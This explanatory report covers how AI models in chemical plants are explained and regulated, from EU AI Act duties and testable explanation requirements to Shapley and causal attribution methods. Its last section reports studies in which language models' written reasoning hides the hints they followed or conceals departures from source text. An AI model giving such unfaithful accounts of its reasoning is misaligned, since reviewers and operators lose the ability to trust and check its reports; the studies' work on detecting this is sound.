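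It is hard to make an explanation both complete and understandable. A complete account of a neural network's estimate would run to thousands of parameters, and according to the same clause, too much transparency can confuse people through information overload. An explanation is therefore best considered complete if it omits nothing that would change the recipient's decision. Suppose the reactor model gives a warning mainly because the stirrer motor is drawing too little current. An explanation that mentions only the rising temperature would be incomplete. The operator also needs to know that the stirrer may have stopped, since restarting it can mix the accumulated reactants all at once.

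An explanation can also be harder to reproduce than the estimate it explains. A frozen model gives the same estimate whenever it receives the same signals, but some explanation methods, such as the randomised input sampling mentioned in the technical report, use random numbers. Two runs on the same warning may therefore rank the signals differently, so the operator might see the jacket temperature named first and an investigator, a month later, the feed rate. Reusing the same random numbers makes the result repeatable, though the ranking could still be an accident of the numbers chosen. A stricter check is to repeat the explanation with many different random sequences and see whether the leading signals stay the same.

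The last criterion, adequacy for the confidence required, depends on the risk. If the owner claims no credit for the adviser, a weak explanation does little harm as long as it doesn't mislead the crew. If the owner has installed a cheaper trip, relying on the adviser's warnings, the same explanation needs much better support.

Clause 9.6 states that requiring a sufficient explanation for every class II system is currently impractical. A class II model therefore does not fail assessment merely because nobody can explain it fully, but the developer should still evaluate methodically how interpretable it is and document the result. Partial methods can help, such as heat maps that show which internal nodes contributed to a decision. Reviewers then check whether the explanation agrees with the safety requirements.

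Partial explanations do not justify safety by themselves. According to clause 9.6, understanding the middle layers of a neural network is not enough, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. Suppose the reactor's engineers find a group of nodes that respond when unreacted material builds up in the vessel. They would know that the model can detect a build-up, but not that it will warn of one, because a later layer might ignore those nodes whenever the pressure is low.

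The clause also suggests avoiding the problem by extracting knowledge from the model and writing it as conventional software. If the engineers find that the model relies mostly on the gap between the heat the feed could have released and the heat the jacket has removed, they can program an alarm on that gap. Reviewers could treat the alarm as class I. It might miss some combinations of signals that the network detects, but the operator would no longer need an explanation method to know why it sounded.

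### Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law in the European Union. Its transparency and human oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, a legal category that covers only some of the models in a plant. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, who uses it. A plant owner who builds a model for the company's own reactor is both provider and deployer.

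The European Commission's consolidated *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that reduce accuracy or create risks, the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs.

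Only one item on that list explicitly mentions explaining an output. It requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. This wording doesn't clearly oblige the provider to build in such capabilities. A supplier could argue that the reactor's operator can interpret a runaway probability of 0.3 without seeing a cause on the screen, after learning how often such warnings have been right and in which conditions the model is unreliable. The argument is reasonable for a well-tested model, but weaker if the operator has to choose between responses that depend on the cause. The duties do not apply yet, so no court has had to decide.

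The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system in a safe state, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

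The power to disregard an output lets an operator ignore a false warning from the reactor adviser, but it doesn't help when the model misses a loss of cooling, because there is no output to disregard. The duty to make anomalies noticeable is more useful here, because it supports a permanent display of whether the adviser is running and receiving valid signals. The stop function turns off the adviser but not the reaction, so in a safe state the screen shows that the adviser is off, and the ordinary alarm and trip still work.

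### Which plant systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first is through a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission describes one of these uses as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on the list. The second is through product law, under Article 6(1) and Annex I, which covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, or is itself a regulated product. In both cases, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules.

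*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the dates and part of the scope. The table applies the amended rules to the versions of the reactor model and to two other kinds of system.

| System | Route | Likely position | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that trips the reactor | Pressure equipment law | High-risk if the vessel needs third-party assessment | From 2 August 2028 |
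| Model that diagnoses the trip's sensors | Pressure equipment law | High-risk on the same condition | From 2 August 2028 |
| Model that advises the operator | Pressure equipment law | Probably high-risk on the same condition | From 2 August 2028 |
| Production optimiser | Pressure equipment law | High-risk on the same condition, if its failure can endanger people | From 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | Annex III | High-risk unless an exception applies | From 2 December 2027 |
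| Safety component of a machine, such as a centrifuge | Machinery law | High-risk if the machine needs third-party assessment, with duties set by machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May, directly support the first row. Their examples of safety components include an AI system that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown. They also count supervising another safety system as a safety function, which covers the sensor diagnosis. The guidelines are advisory, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). The guidelines also predate the Omnibus, but the amended Act keeps their central definition, under which a component fulfils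 a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or limit harm to people or property.

The adviser's status is less clear because it only warns. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects of user assistance", and a supplier might try to describe the adviser that way. However, the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material determine the system's purpose, so a supplier who advertises early warning of runaways would find it hard to deny a safety purpose. The draft guidelines also list detecting situations that could injure people as a preventive function. It is still uncertain whether a program in the control room is part of the vessel that pressure equipment law regulates, but the European Commission takes a broad view and includes add-ons and remote services.

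Under the amended Article 6, a system with no safety purpose still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's example is a program that improves combustion in a household gas appliance, where a fault could produce carbon monoxide. The optimiser has no safety purpose, but it also counts if it can overfeed the reactor. Fixed limits outside the model that make a dangerous overfeed impossible would support both usage level D and the legal argument that the optimiser is not a safety component.

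All of these reactor systems depend on the third-party condition. Pressure equipment law requires an outside body for vessels in the higher hazard categories, and a pressurised reactor with dangerous contents will almost certainly be in one of them. The law does not cover vessels designed for no more than 0.5 bar above atmospheric pressure. The same adviser might not have to meet Articles 13 and 14 when used with such a vessel, even if the chemistry is just as dangerous, so the legal category is a poor measure of how much explanation the operator needs.

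The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Annex III conditions for utilities as a narrow gateway, because the provider must intend the system as a safety component. A model that protects the pressure in a gas network clearly qualifies. A model that monitors a power station's boiler probably does too, although generating electricity may not count as supplying it. If a chemical works heats a nearby town, models on its boilers could be high-risk under Annex III, but models on its reactors could be high-risk only under product law.

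As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind any plant owner, and some will remain exempt for longer. Under the Omnibus, a system already in service on its compliance date must meet the duties only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union extends this grace period to later units of the same type and model. A supplier could sell its first reactor adviser in 2027 and keep selling the unchanged design after August 2028. The Commission also has until 2 August 2027 to specify cases where existing product law gives equal protection, and in those cases it may limit several duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14.

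The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from January 2027 and covers equipment such as centrifuges and compressors. The Omnibus moved it to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so Articles 13 and 14 of the Act no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the new ones on transparency and oversight may not yet apply.

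### What nuclear regulators look for

Nuclear regulators have concentrated instead on how to assess a system whose reasoning nobody can trace. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, finds that opaque decision-making and the lack of a specification make hazard analysis very difficult, and that testing can only partly make up for them. It recommends analysing the whole system that contains the AI, including its users, before analysing the AI component. The study is advisory, so it creates no duty for operators of nuclear sites.

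It may also require operators to act as intelligent supervisors who diagnose faults in the AI as they emerge. For the reactor, an explanation should therefore help the operator judge whether the reactor is in danger and whether the model is reliable enough to assess that. An explanation that names a falling jacket temperature helps with the first, but the operator also needs to know if the model is working from a dead sensor or a recipe that was not in its training data. When the operator has only minutes to act, a plain statement that the inputs are outside the training range is more useful than a detailed diagnosis.

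*Einsatz und Qualifizierung von Methoden der künstlichen Intelligenz in kerntechnischen Anlagen* (Gebhardt, Mbonjo and Shvab, 2024) examines ways to qualify AI for nuclear use. It is a non-binding research report from GRS, Germany's expert organisation for nuclear safety. The federal office that published the report notes that it does not necessarily share the views expressed there. In assessing the methods, the report considers the lack of traceability in AI algorithms, the difficulty of verifying them, and the conflict between AI's statistical nature and the demand for deterministic behaviour. This conflict also applies to explanations, since a regulator who expects the same input to produce the same response is unlikely to accept an explanation that changes from one run to the next.

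Gebhardt and colleagues distinguish symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, from systems such as neural networks that learn patterns from data. Choosing explicit rules is one way to regain traceability. However, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, even decision trees, which people usually regard as readable, quickly become too complex to understand in real applications.

### Writing a requirement that can fail

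A useful requirement specifies who needs the explanation, for which decision, and what result would count as failure. An assessor could not test the requirement "the system shall be explainable". A supplier might demonstrate a coloured chart of internal nodes that takes ten minutes to compute and that only the developer can read, and the assessor would have no grounds to reject it.

The requirement below applies to the version of the model that advises the operator, with the SIL 2 trip and the ordinary alarm still in place. The numbers are illustrative and assume that the model meets the earlier criterion of warning at least five minutes before the temperature reaches 100 °C.

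| Part | Requirement | Assessor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The explanation is for the operator on shift at the reactor console and uses the plant's own names and units. | Show 20 recorded warnings to each of six operators who had no part in the design. In at least 108 of the 120 trials, the operator identifies the right equipment to check. |
| Decision | The explanation supports the decision whether to stop the feed by hand. | Check that the operating procedure contains this decision and gives an action for every kind of explanation the screen can show. |
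| Content | The screen names at most three signals that raised the estimate, with the present value and normal range of each at that stage of the batch. It also states whether all inputs are within the training range. | Compare the displayed values with the plant's records for 50 warnings. Feed in readings outside the training range and check that the screen reports every one. |
| Time limit | The explanation appears within 2 seconds of the warning, and the operator can decide within 60 seconds. | Measure the delay while the computer handles its heaviest load of alarms. Time the operators in the 120 trials. |
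| Faithfulness | For at least 95% of warnings, resetting the named signals to normal values cancels the warning, and resetting all the other signals leaves it active. | Apply both resets to 93 warnings that the developer has never seen. Accept no more than one failure. |
| No valid explanation | If the explanation is late, or an input is missing or outside the training range, the warning still appears on time with the words "cause unknown". The operator then stops the feed. | Switch off the explanation software, slow it down and disconnect a sensor, in separate runs. Check the warning and the operator's response each time. |
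| No warning | The screen always shows whether the adviser is running with valid inputs. | Stop the model during a quiet period and check that the screen changes within 10 seconds. |
| Records | The system keeps the inputs, estimate, explanation, times, operator's action and software versions for ten years. | Choose 20 stored warnings and generate the estimate and explanation again. All 20 must match. |

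The faithfulness test has two halves, which correspond to "correct" and "complete" in clause 8.3. An explanation is incorrect if the warning persists after the tester resets the named signals, which means the warning did not depend on them. It is incomplete if the warning disappears when the tester resets the unnamed signals, because at least one of them mattered. The replacement values should come from a normal batch at the same stage, because arbitrary values could create combinations that no reactor produces.

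The 95% figure comes from the credit the owner has already claimed, which allows the operator to miss one loss of cooling in ten. A pessimistic assumption is that an operator who acts on the adviser always fails to stop the feed after an unfaithful explanation. If 5% of explanations are unfaithful, they use up 0.05 of the permitted 0.1. The operator may then miss no more than about one in nineteen of the remaining cases, since 0.05 / 0.95 is about 0.053. If 10% were unfaithful, they would use up the whole allowance and leave none for ordinary human error. The real effect is probably smaller, because the ordinary alarm still sounds and an operator can do the right thing for the wrong reason, but the calculation gives the owner and the assessor a basis for debating the threshold.

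The number of test warnings is based on the technical report's recommendation to derive the size of a test set from the target failure rate and the level of confidence. If the true share of faithful explanations were only 95%, the chance of seeing at most one failure in 93 independent tests would be just under 5%. An assessor who sees no more than one failure can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is above 95%. With no failures, 59 tests would be enough. The result holds only if the test warnings resemble those the plant will produce, and most of this reactor's test warnings come from a simulator.

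Clause 8.3 and Article 13 do not cover what should happen when there is no valid explanation. A badly written requirement can do harm if it makes the software suppress any warning it cannot explain. If the model detects 95 of 100 losses of cooling and the explanation fails for one in ten of those, about 86 warnings reach the operator instead of 95. The software must therefore issue every warning without waiting for an explanation. Stopping the feed when the cause is unknown will sometimes ruin a batch, and the owner should count how often, because a crew that has lost several batches to unexplained warnings will be tempted to ignore the next one.

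The owner keeps records for ten years because cooling fails only once in ten years on average. An owner who deleted them after twelve months would, about nine-tenths of the time, have no record of how the adviser behaved in a real loss of cooling. The records include the software versions because running old signals through a retrained model would show an investigator what the new model would have displayed, not what the operator saw.

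The process engineer, the developer and the assessor each need a separate requirement. The process engineer, for example, might have a day to decide whether to change the recipe, and would find a ranking of every signal more useful than a list of three. A single requirement for all readers would bring back the conflict between completeness and understanding, and the operator would have too much to read.

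## How are explanations of plant models computed, and how accurate are they?

The reactor's adviser is required to display, within 2 seconds, at most three signals that raised the risk estimate, and the explanation must pass a faithfulness test. A neural network outputs only the estimate, so the developer has to either apply an explanation method to the finished network or choose a different kind of model. Six families of explanation are in use, and they explain different things about the same warning.

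| Family | Output for a runaway warning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A number for each signal, such as 0.45 for temperature and 0.35 for coolant flow | How much did each signal add to the estimate? |
| Counterfactual | A similar set of readings for which the model gives no warning | What would have to be different? |
| Surrogate | A short rule that imitates the model, such as "warn if temperature is above 90 °C and coolant flow is below half" | What simple rule comes close to the model? |
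| Model readable by construction | The model's own formula, rules or weights | How does the model calculate the estimate? |
| Causal model | A chain of events, such as a stopped pump, then low coolant flow, then high temperature | What in the plant started this? |
| Text from a language model | Two or three sentences | Whatever its input material can answer |

Research on explainable AI for process plants is at an early stage. Di Bonito, Campanile and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence in Process Engineering* and found mostly exploratory work, much of it using simulated or third-party data because companies rarely share their own.

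### Feature attribution and a two-signal case

Feature attribution gives each signal a share of the model's output. The best-known way to calculate the shares is the Shapley value from game theory, which treats the signals as players who produce a result together. *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives the formula for the share φ of signal i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

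n is the number of signals, |S| is the number of signals in the set S, and v(S) is the model's output when the signals in S have their actual values and all the others have normal (baseline) values. The sum covers every set S that leaves out signal i. The result is the average change in the output when signal i switches from its baseline to its actual value, taken over every possible order of switching the signals.

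Suppose the reactor model's risk score is 0.1 at baseline, 0.4 with high temperature alone, 0.3 with low coolant flow alone and 0.9 with both. Two signals have two possible orders, so each change has a weight of one half:

temperature = ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45

coolant flow = ½ × (0.3 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35

The shares add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. High temperature alone adds 0.3 and low flow alone adds 0.2. The remaining 0.3 appears only when both are present, and the formula splits it equally between them.

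The screen would therefore list temperature first, even though low coolant flow is causing the high temperature. The calculation is correct, because it measures how the score depends on the inputs, and the score depends more on temperature than on coolant flow.

The faithfulness test in the requirement might not catch this. Suppose the adviser warns when the score reaches 0.35, and the screen lists only temperature. Resetting temperature lowers the score to 0.3 and cancels the warning, while resetting the coolant flow leaves the score at 0.4 and the warning active. The explanation passes even though it omits the coolant flow. If the warning threshold were 0.5, the explanation would fail, because resetting the coolant flow alone would also cancel the warning.

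Integrated gradients is another common attribution method. It needs access to the inside of the model, where it measures how sensitive the output is to each signal. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, write it as:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + a(x − x′))/∂xᵢ da

F is the model, x the actual readings and x′ the baseline. As a goes from 0 to 1, each signal moves in a straight line from its baseline to its actual value, and the method multiplies the signal's change by the model's average sensitivity to it along the way. The formula 0.1 + 0.3T + 0.2C + 0.3TC reproduces the four scores in the example if T (temperature) and C (coolant flow) are 0 when normal and 1 when abnormal. The sensitivity to temperature is then 0.3 + 0.3a, which averages 0.45, and to flow it is 0.2 + 0.3a, which averages 0.35. The two methods agree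 exactly, and both rank temperature, the symptom, first.

Shapley values take much more computation. Two signals have four possible sets, but 20 signals have about a million, and there are far more if each reading from the last ten minutes counts as a separate player. Programs such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) therefore estimate the shares from a sample of sets. *GRAIL* (2026), which proposes a method for time series, measured the resulting error on a synthetic example. With 128 random orderings, the ranking had a 0.98 correlation with that of a much longer run, but the error on each share was still about 14% of the average share. In the two-signal case, that error would be about 0.06, so temperature and flow would sometimes swap ranks.

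### Why process signals are hard to explain

To calculate v(S), a program has to give the model combinations of readings that never occurred. Some are physically possible, such as high temperature with normal coolant flow, but with more signals the program would also combine a vessel temperature of 98 °C with the pressure of a vessel at 80 °C. *XAI for Operations in the Process Industry* (Kotriwala, Kloepper et al., 2021), a paper mostly from the automation company ABB, warns that changing each point of each signal separately produces unrealistic or even infeasible samples, with unclear effects on the attribution. The network was not trained on such readings, so its output for them can be almost anything, and that output is included in the average.

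*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests eight methods, including integrated gradients and the SHAP variant KernelSHAP, on three formulas with known answers. In one case, a later reading is always an exact multiple of an earlier one, and the formula includes a term for any departure from that multiple. This term is always zero in the data, so the earlier reading should get no importance. All eight methods gave it some importance because they respond to combinations of readings that never occur.

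It is debatable whether this counts as an error in a plant. The readings from two sensors keep a fixed relation only until one of the sensors fails, and then the hidden term changes the estimate. An operator can ignore the possibility of a failure while the sensors work, but an assessor would want to know about it.

Time lags also cause errors in explanations. In another of the three formulas, the earlier reading affects the forecast only through the later one, so its direct importance is again zero. ShapTime, an adaptation of Shapley values to time series, gave it an importance of 1.27. TS-MULE gave it 0.01, which the paper also counts as a failure, though no operator would notice an error that small. A lag can also leave the cause outside the model's input data. If unreacted material builds up while the reactor is too cold and the model receives only the last ten minutes of data, an attribution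 made half an hour later cannot include the cold phase.

A batch reactor also has several normal states, since heating, feeding and cooling each have their own typical readings. *Enhancing Operator's Trust in AI-Based Process Monitoring Technologies* (2022) points out that attribution methods with a single baseline give wrong explanations even in normal operation, because they treat any departure from the baseline as a change. It proposes a separate explainer for each operating mode and a selector that identifies the current mode from live data. The developer then has to test the selector too, because using the feeding explainer during heating would give wrong reasons. Chip makers have similar difficulties. *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* (2025), which uses data from a real factory, criticises standard Shapley values for assuming unrealistic process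 routes and depending on an arbitrary baseline.

### Attribution for fault diagnosis and control

Much of the published work uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables and 20 predefined faults. Gravanis and colleagues applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a neural network that identifies these faults, and averaged the attributions over the first 100 samples after each fault began. The two methods mostly identified the same signals but differed on four faults.

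The two methods agreed on one of the faults, a varying inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. The network recognised this fault with 99% accuracy, and both methods attributed its output to the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling water valve. All three change as a result of the fault, the valve because the control system moves it to compensate. No sensor in the benchmark measures the inlet temperature, so no attribution method could have identified the cause.

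When the feed composition varied, SHAP ranked the compressor's work first, while integrated gradients ranked the reactor's cooling water outlet temperature first. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative in this case because the signals it identified had moved further from normal. But that judgement is based on the plant's behaviour, and a signal can move far from normal without influencing the network. The comparison therefore does not show which method identified the signals the network actually relied on.

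In *Enhancing Human Operators Trust in MPC Controllers Through an Explainable AI Methodology*, Pathak, Srinivasan and Srinivasan (2024) applied attribution to model-predictive control, in which a controller predicts how the plant will respond and chooses the best sequence of moves. They simulated such a controller on an exothermic stirred-tank reactor, trained a neural network to imitate it, and ran KernelSHAP on the network. In the one test they report, the feed concentration moved steadily to a new level, and KernelSHAP gave it the largest attribution. The outlet concentration received a smaller one, and the feed temperature, which had not changed, received none.

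This agrees with process knowledge, but the test was easy because only one disturbance changed, so almost any method would have ranked it first. The attribution also describes the imitation of the controller, and would be wrong wherever the imitation differs from the controller itself. No operators took part in the test.

### Counterfactuals, surrogates and readable models

In *Potential for Counterfactual Explanations to Support Digitalized Plant Operations*, Bhakte and Srinivasan (2024) simulated a jacketed exothermic reactor much like the running example. Their network uses six signals to distinguish two normal states and five faults. To explain a result, their program uses integrated gradients to identify the key signals, then finds the nearest samples of the predicted state and of the next most likely states. Because these samples come from the training data, none is physically impossible.

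In the test run, the coolant temperature drifted downwards. Early on, the network gave catalyst deactivation a probability of 0.42, the actual fault 0.34 and normal operation 0.24. The past samples showed that the current readings were close to all three states, which is useful for an operator who might otherwise trust the first diagnosis. The network settled on the right diagnosis 11 samples after the fault began.

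The counterfactual also gave the coolant and reactor temperatures that would count as normal again. An operator can change the coolant temperature directly, but the reactor temperature depends on it, so a counterfactual does not by itself tell the operator what to do. Bhakte and Srinivasan did not test the display with operators.

Surrogate methods explain a model by approximating it with a simpler one. LIME, a popular example, fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour around one input. Kotriwala and colleagues report that it performs poorly on time series, probably because the data have so many dimensions and the formula is linear. Even in the two-signal case, a linear formula cannot represent the extra 0.3 that appears only when temperature and flow are both abnormal.

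A surrogate can also appear more accurate than it is. If the reactor model warns in 1% of one-minute intervals, the rule "never warn" agrees with it 99% of the time. An assessor should ask how often the surrogate agrees with the model when the model warns.

When people can read a model directly, as with the heat balance with three coefficients, the model itself is the explanation. The self-enforcing network is a neural network that is meant to be readable in this way, and its developers propose it for safety-related systems. It has two layers and no random starting values. Experts fill in a table of how strongly each input should count towards each result. Each weight is a table entry multiplied by a fixed learning rate and an importance factor, so anyone can recalculate it by hand. The output is a sum with one term for each input, and that term is the input's Shapley value. However, such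 a sum cannot represent a danger that arises only from a combination of signals.

The developers are testing the network as an additional monitor for a mine hoist. In their published example, the network instead grades AI projects against 44 requirements and suggests a safety integrity level (SIL). For a deep-learning project with some early work on explainability, one of the network's two scoring methods suggested SIL 1 and the other classed the project as unsuitable. The table entries are the developers' own judgements, and although the network makes them traceable, they may still be wrong.

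Some networks are only partly readable. *SCCAM* (2023) describes a fault classifier with built-in attention, internal weights that show which signals the network emphasises. Researchers still dispute whether such weights explain the output faithfully.

### Causal models

A causal model adds the direction of influence. Suppose the reactor's engineers specify that low coolant flow always leads to high temperature. Low flow alone then brings high temperature with it, so its score becomes 0.9 instead of 0.3. High temperature alone still scores 0.4, because it doesn't reduce the flow. The Shapley formula now gives:

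coolant flow = ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.65

temperature = ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.9) = 0.15

The cause now ranks first, although the network has not changed. The new ranking depends entirely on what the engineers specified about the plant, so an error in their specification would make it wrong.

Causal discovery algorithms can also estimate the directions from data. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling, 2025) used SHAP to reduce the 52 Tennessee Eastman variables to ten, then ran five of these algorithms on the ten. A neural network using the ten variables was as accurate overall at detecting faults as one using all 52 (0.872), but the causal graphs differed. One algorithm placed the liquid flow out of the stripper, a column that cleans the product, at the start of the chain. Another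 put the reactor's cooling water flow there, and a third found that the stripper temperature had the strongest direct influence on faults.

Dos Santos and colleagues emphasise that cooling and stripper variables were important in all five graphs, as they were in the SHAP ranking. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the ten variables had been selected using SHAP. An engineer deciding which equipment to inspect would get different advice from different algorithms.

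Physical laws are a firmer basis for explanations where engineers can write them as equations. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (2024) describes PRO-AID, a diagnostic program that compares readings with relations that a fault-free system must satisfy. Each mismatch points to certain faults. For the reactor, one relation would be that the cooling water gains as much heat as the jacket removes. This method requires building the physical models and installing enough sensors for them.

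The causes of small disturbances remain difficult to identify. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) finds, in simulations with a known cause, that a Shapley-based root-cause score can identify the wrong variable as the cause when the disturbance is smaller than the normal noise. Early warning systems have to work with these small deviations.

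The reference answers in these studies can also be doubtful. *SCCAM* takes variable 9, the reactor temperature, as the true root cause of the cooling water fault described above. The reactor temperature is a symptom of that fault, so a method that identifies the symptom instead of the cause is scored as fully correct.

### How developers test faithfulness

A deletion test removes signals in order of their attributed importance and records how quickly the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the top signals should change the output more than removing random ones. An insertion test starts with no signals and adds them back in the same order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) ran both tests on 30 series of sales data, and the attributions clearly beat random order. The results varied widely between series, with a standard deviation in the deletion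 test about as large as the average effect. The method is therefore better than chance over many forecasts, but a single explanation can be much worse than average. The reactor's requirement counts failures warning by warning because an operator acts on a single explanation.

A deletion test must also replace the removed signal with something, which can again create impossible inputs. *GRAIL* fills the gaps with realistic signals from a generative model. It then compares each part's attributed importance with how much the model responds to its removal. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for a perfect match, was 0.774 on a dataset from chip manufacturing and between 0.657 and 0.921 on the other five. GRAIL outperformed twelve other methods on every dataset, but the test used the same kind of replacement as GRAIL, which gives it an advantage.

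Another test replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers. The explanations should then change completely, because the network has lost what it learned in training. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for testing time-series explanations, cites the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues that introduced these "sanity checks" for image classifiers. Some popular methods failed because they produced much the same picture for the trained and the randomised network. A supplier could run this check on the reactor model in an afternoon, but neither Gravanis and colleagues nor Bhakte and Srinivasan report one.

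Testers can also generate data in which they know the right answer. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) does this to avoid the judgement calls involved in removing signals. However, *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) acknowledges that its synthetic patterns have the structure its method is designed to detect, so the results may favour that method.

With a plant simulator, the tester knows which fault was introduced, but not which signals the network used to recognise it. Suppose the simulated cooling failures all have high batch numbers, and the network has learned to rely on the batch number. A faithful explanation would name the batch number and fail a test that compares explanations with the simulated fault, while an unfaithful one that named the coolant flow would pass. The test would then miss that the network can't reliably detect cooling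 failures in the real plant, where they don't depend on the batch number.

Agreement between methods is the weakest of these tests. SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same shares in the two-signal case because they are based on similar ideas, so the second result added no independent evidence. Disagreement is more useful because it shows an assessor which warnings to examine by hand.

### Text written by language models

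An operator with minutes to act would rather read a sentence than a list of shares, and a language model can write that sentence. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, tested such explanations on 260 simulated incidents from a tank and a heated vessel. Conventional detectors attributed each incident to a process change, an instrument failure or data corrupted in transit, or left the cause undetermined. A language model then explained the decision. A program verified that the text named the decided cause, quoted only numbers from the evidence and recommended a suitable check. If the text failed, a fixed template replaced it.

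Four small models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, passed these checks in 1,296 of 1,300 cases. But Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted texts by hand and found four unfaithful to the evidence. The detectors had also made the wrong decision in 26 incidents, and every accepted text for those incidents gave the wrong cause.

Explanations must also arrive within the reactor's 2-second limit. The largest model included a measurement in 65% of its texts but typically took 15 seconds on a single graphics card. The smallest took 0.23 seconds but mostly repeated the definition of the cause. Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, was a reasonable compromise, with measurements in 45% of its texts and a typical delay of 0.6 seconds.

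The models were much worse at making the decision themselves. Given the same evidence as the detectors, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. These were small models, but larger ones also have trouble. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a summary of 150 simulated Tennessee Eastman runs. The models alone were right in 64.67% of cases. When they were also given a conventional classifier's diagnosis, they were right in 77.43%, but the classifier alone was right in 83.33%. When a model was wrong and the classifier right, the model kept its own answer in 140 of 295 cases. A developer who adds a language model to a good diagnostic program should therefore compare the combination with the program alone.

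Limiting a language model's input helps keep its wording accurate. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) gave a model only the fault, the equipment and the required action from a plant database, and found no invented equipment or faults in the resulting texts. *OperAItor* (2026), a system for chemical plants, prompts the language model for evidence for and against each possible fault, and for checks that would distinguish between the faults. The reactor operator could use this evidence and these checks to find out that the first diagnosis is wrong.

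### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this text explains the answer only if the answer depends on it. If the model can get from the question to the answer without the written reasoning, that reasoning may be plausible and even correct, but it does not show how the model reached its answer.

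Models often fail to meet this condition. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models followed a hint in the question, such as an expert's supposed opinion, without mentioning it in their reasoning. In a control room, the hint could be a note from the last shift that the pump was at fault.

Du and colleagues also measured which steps of the reasoning matter. They stopped small open models at each step of a mathematics problem, let them finish 50 times from there, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two almost identical steps proposed checking for an error, but one made no difference while the other raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. A reviewer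 who reads a chain of thought therefore cannot reliably tell which steps produced the answer. The study covers mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so its figures may not hold for large models that diagnose plant faults.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined larger models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source text. Of Claude Sonnet's reasoning texts, 65.1% contained an argument for departing from the source, often that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o's most common failure was an undisclosed departure from the source. DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of cases. Undisclosed departures are harder for a reviewer to find because the reasoning contains nothing to object to.

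Developers can train models to give more faithful reasoning, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that gains on one measure may not carry over to others, so it is safer to test the reasoning in the particular use. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the factors the model called decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The reactor's reset test does the same for signals. If a language model predicts a runaway and gives low coolant flow as the reason, the tester restores the flow in the data, changes nothing else and asks again. If the model still predicts a runaway but now attributes it to the stirrer, its first reason was probably not the real one.

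## What do explanations change when an operator acts on the output?

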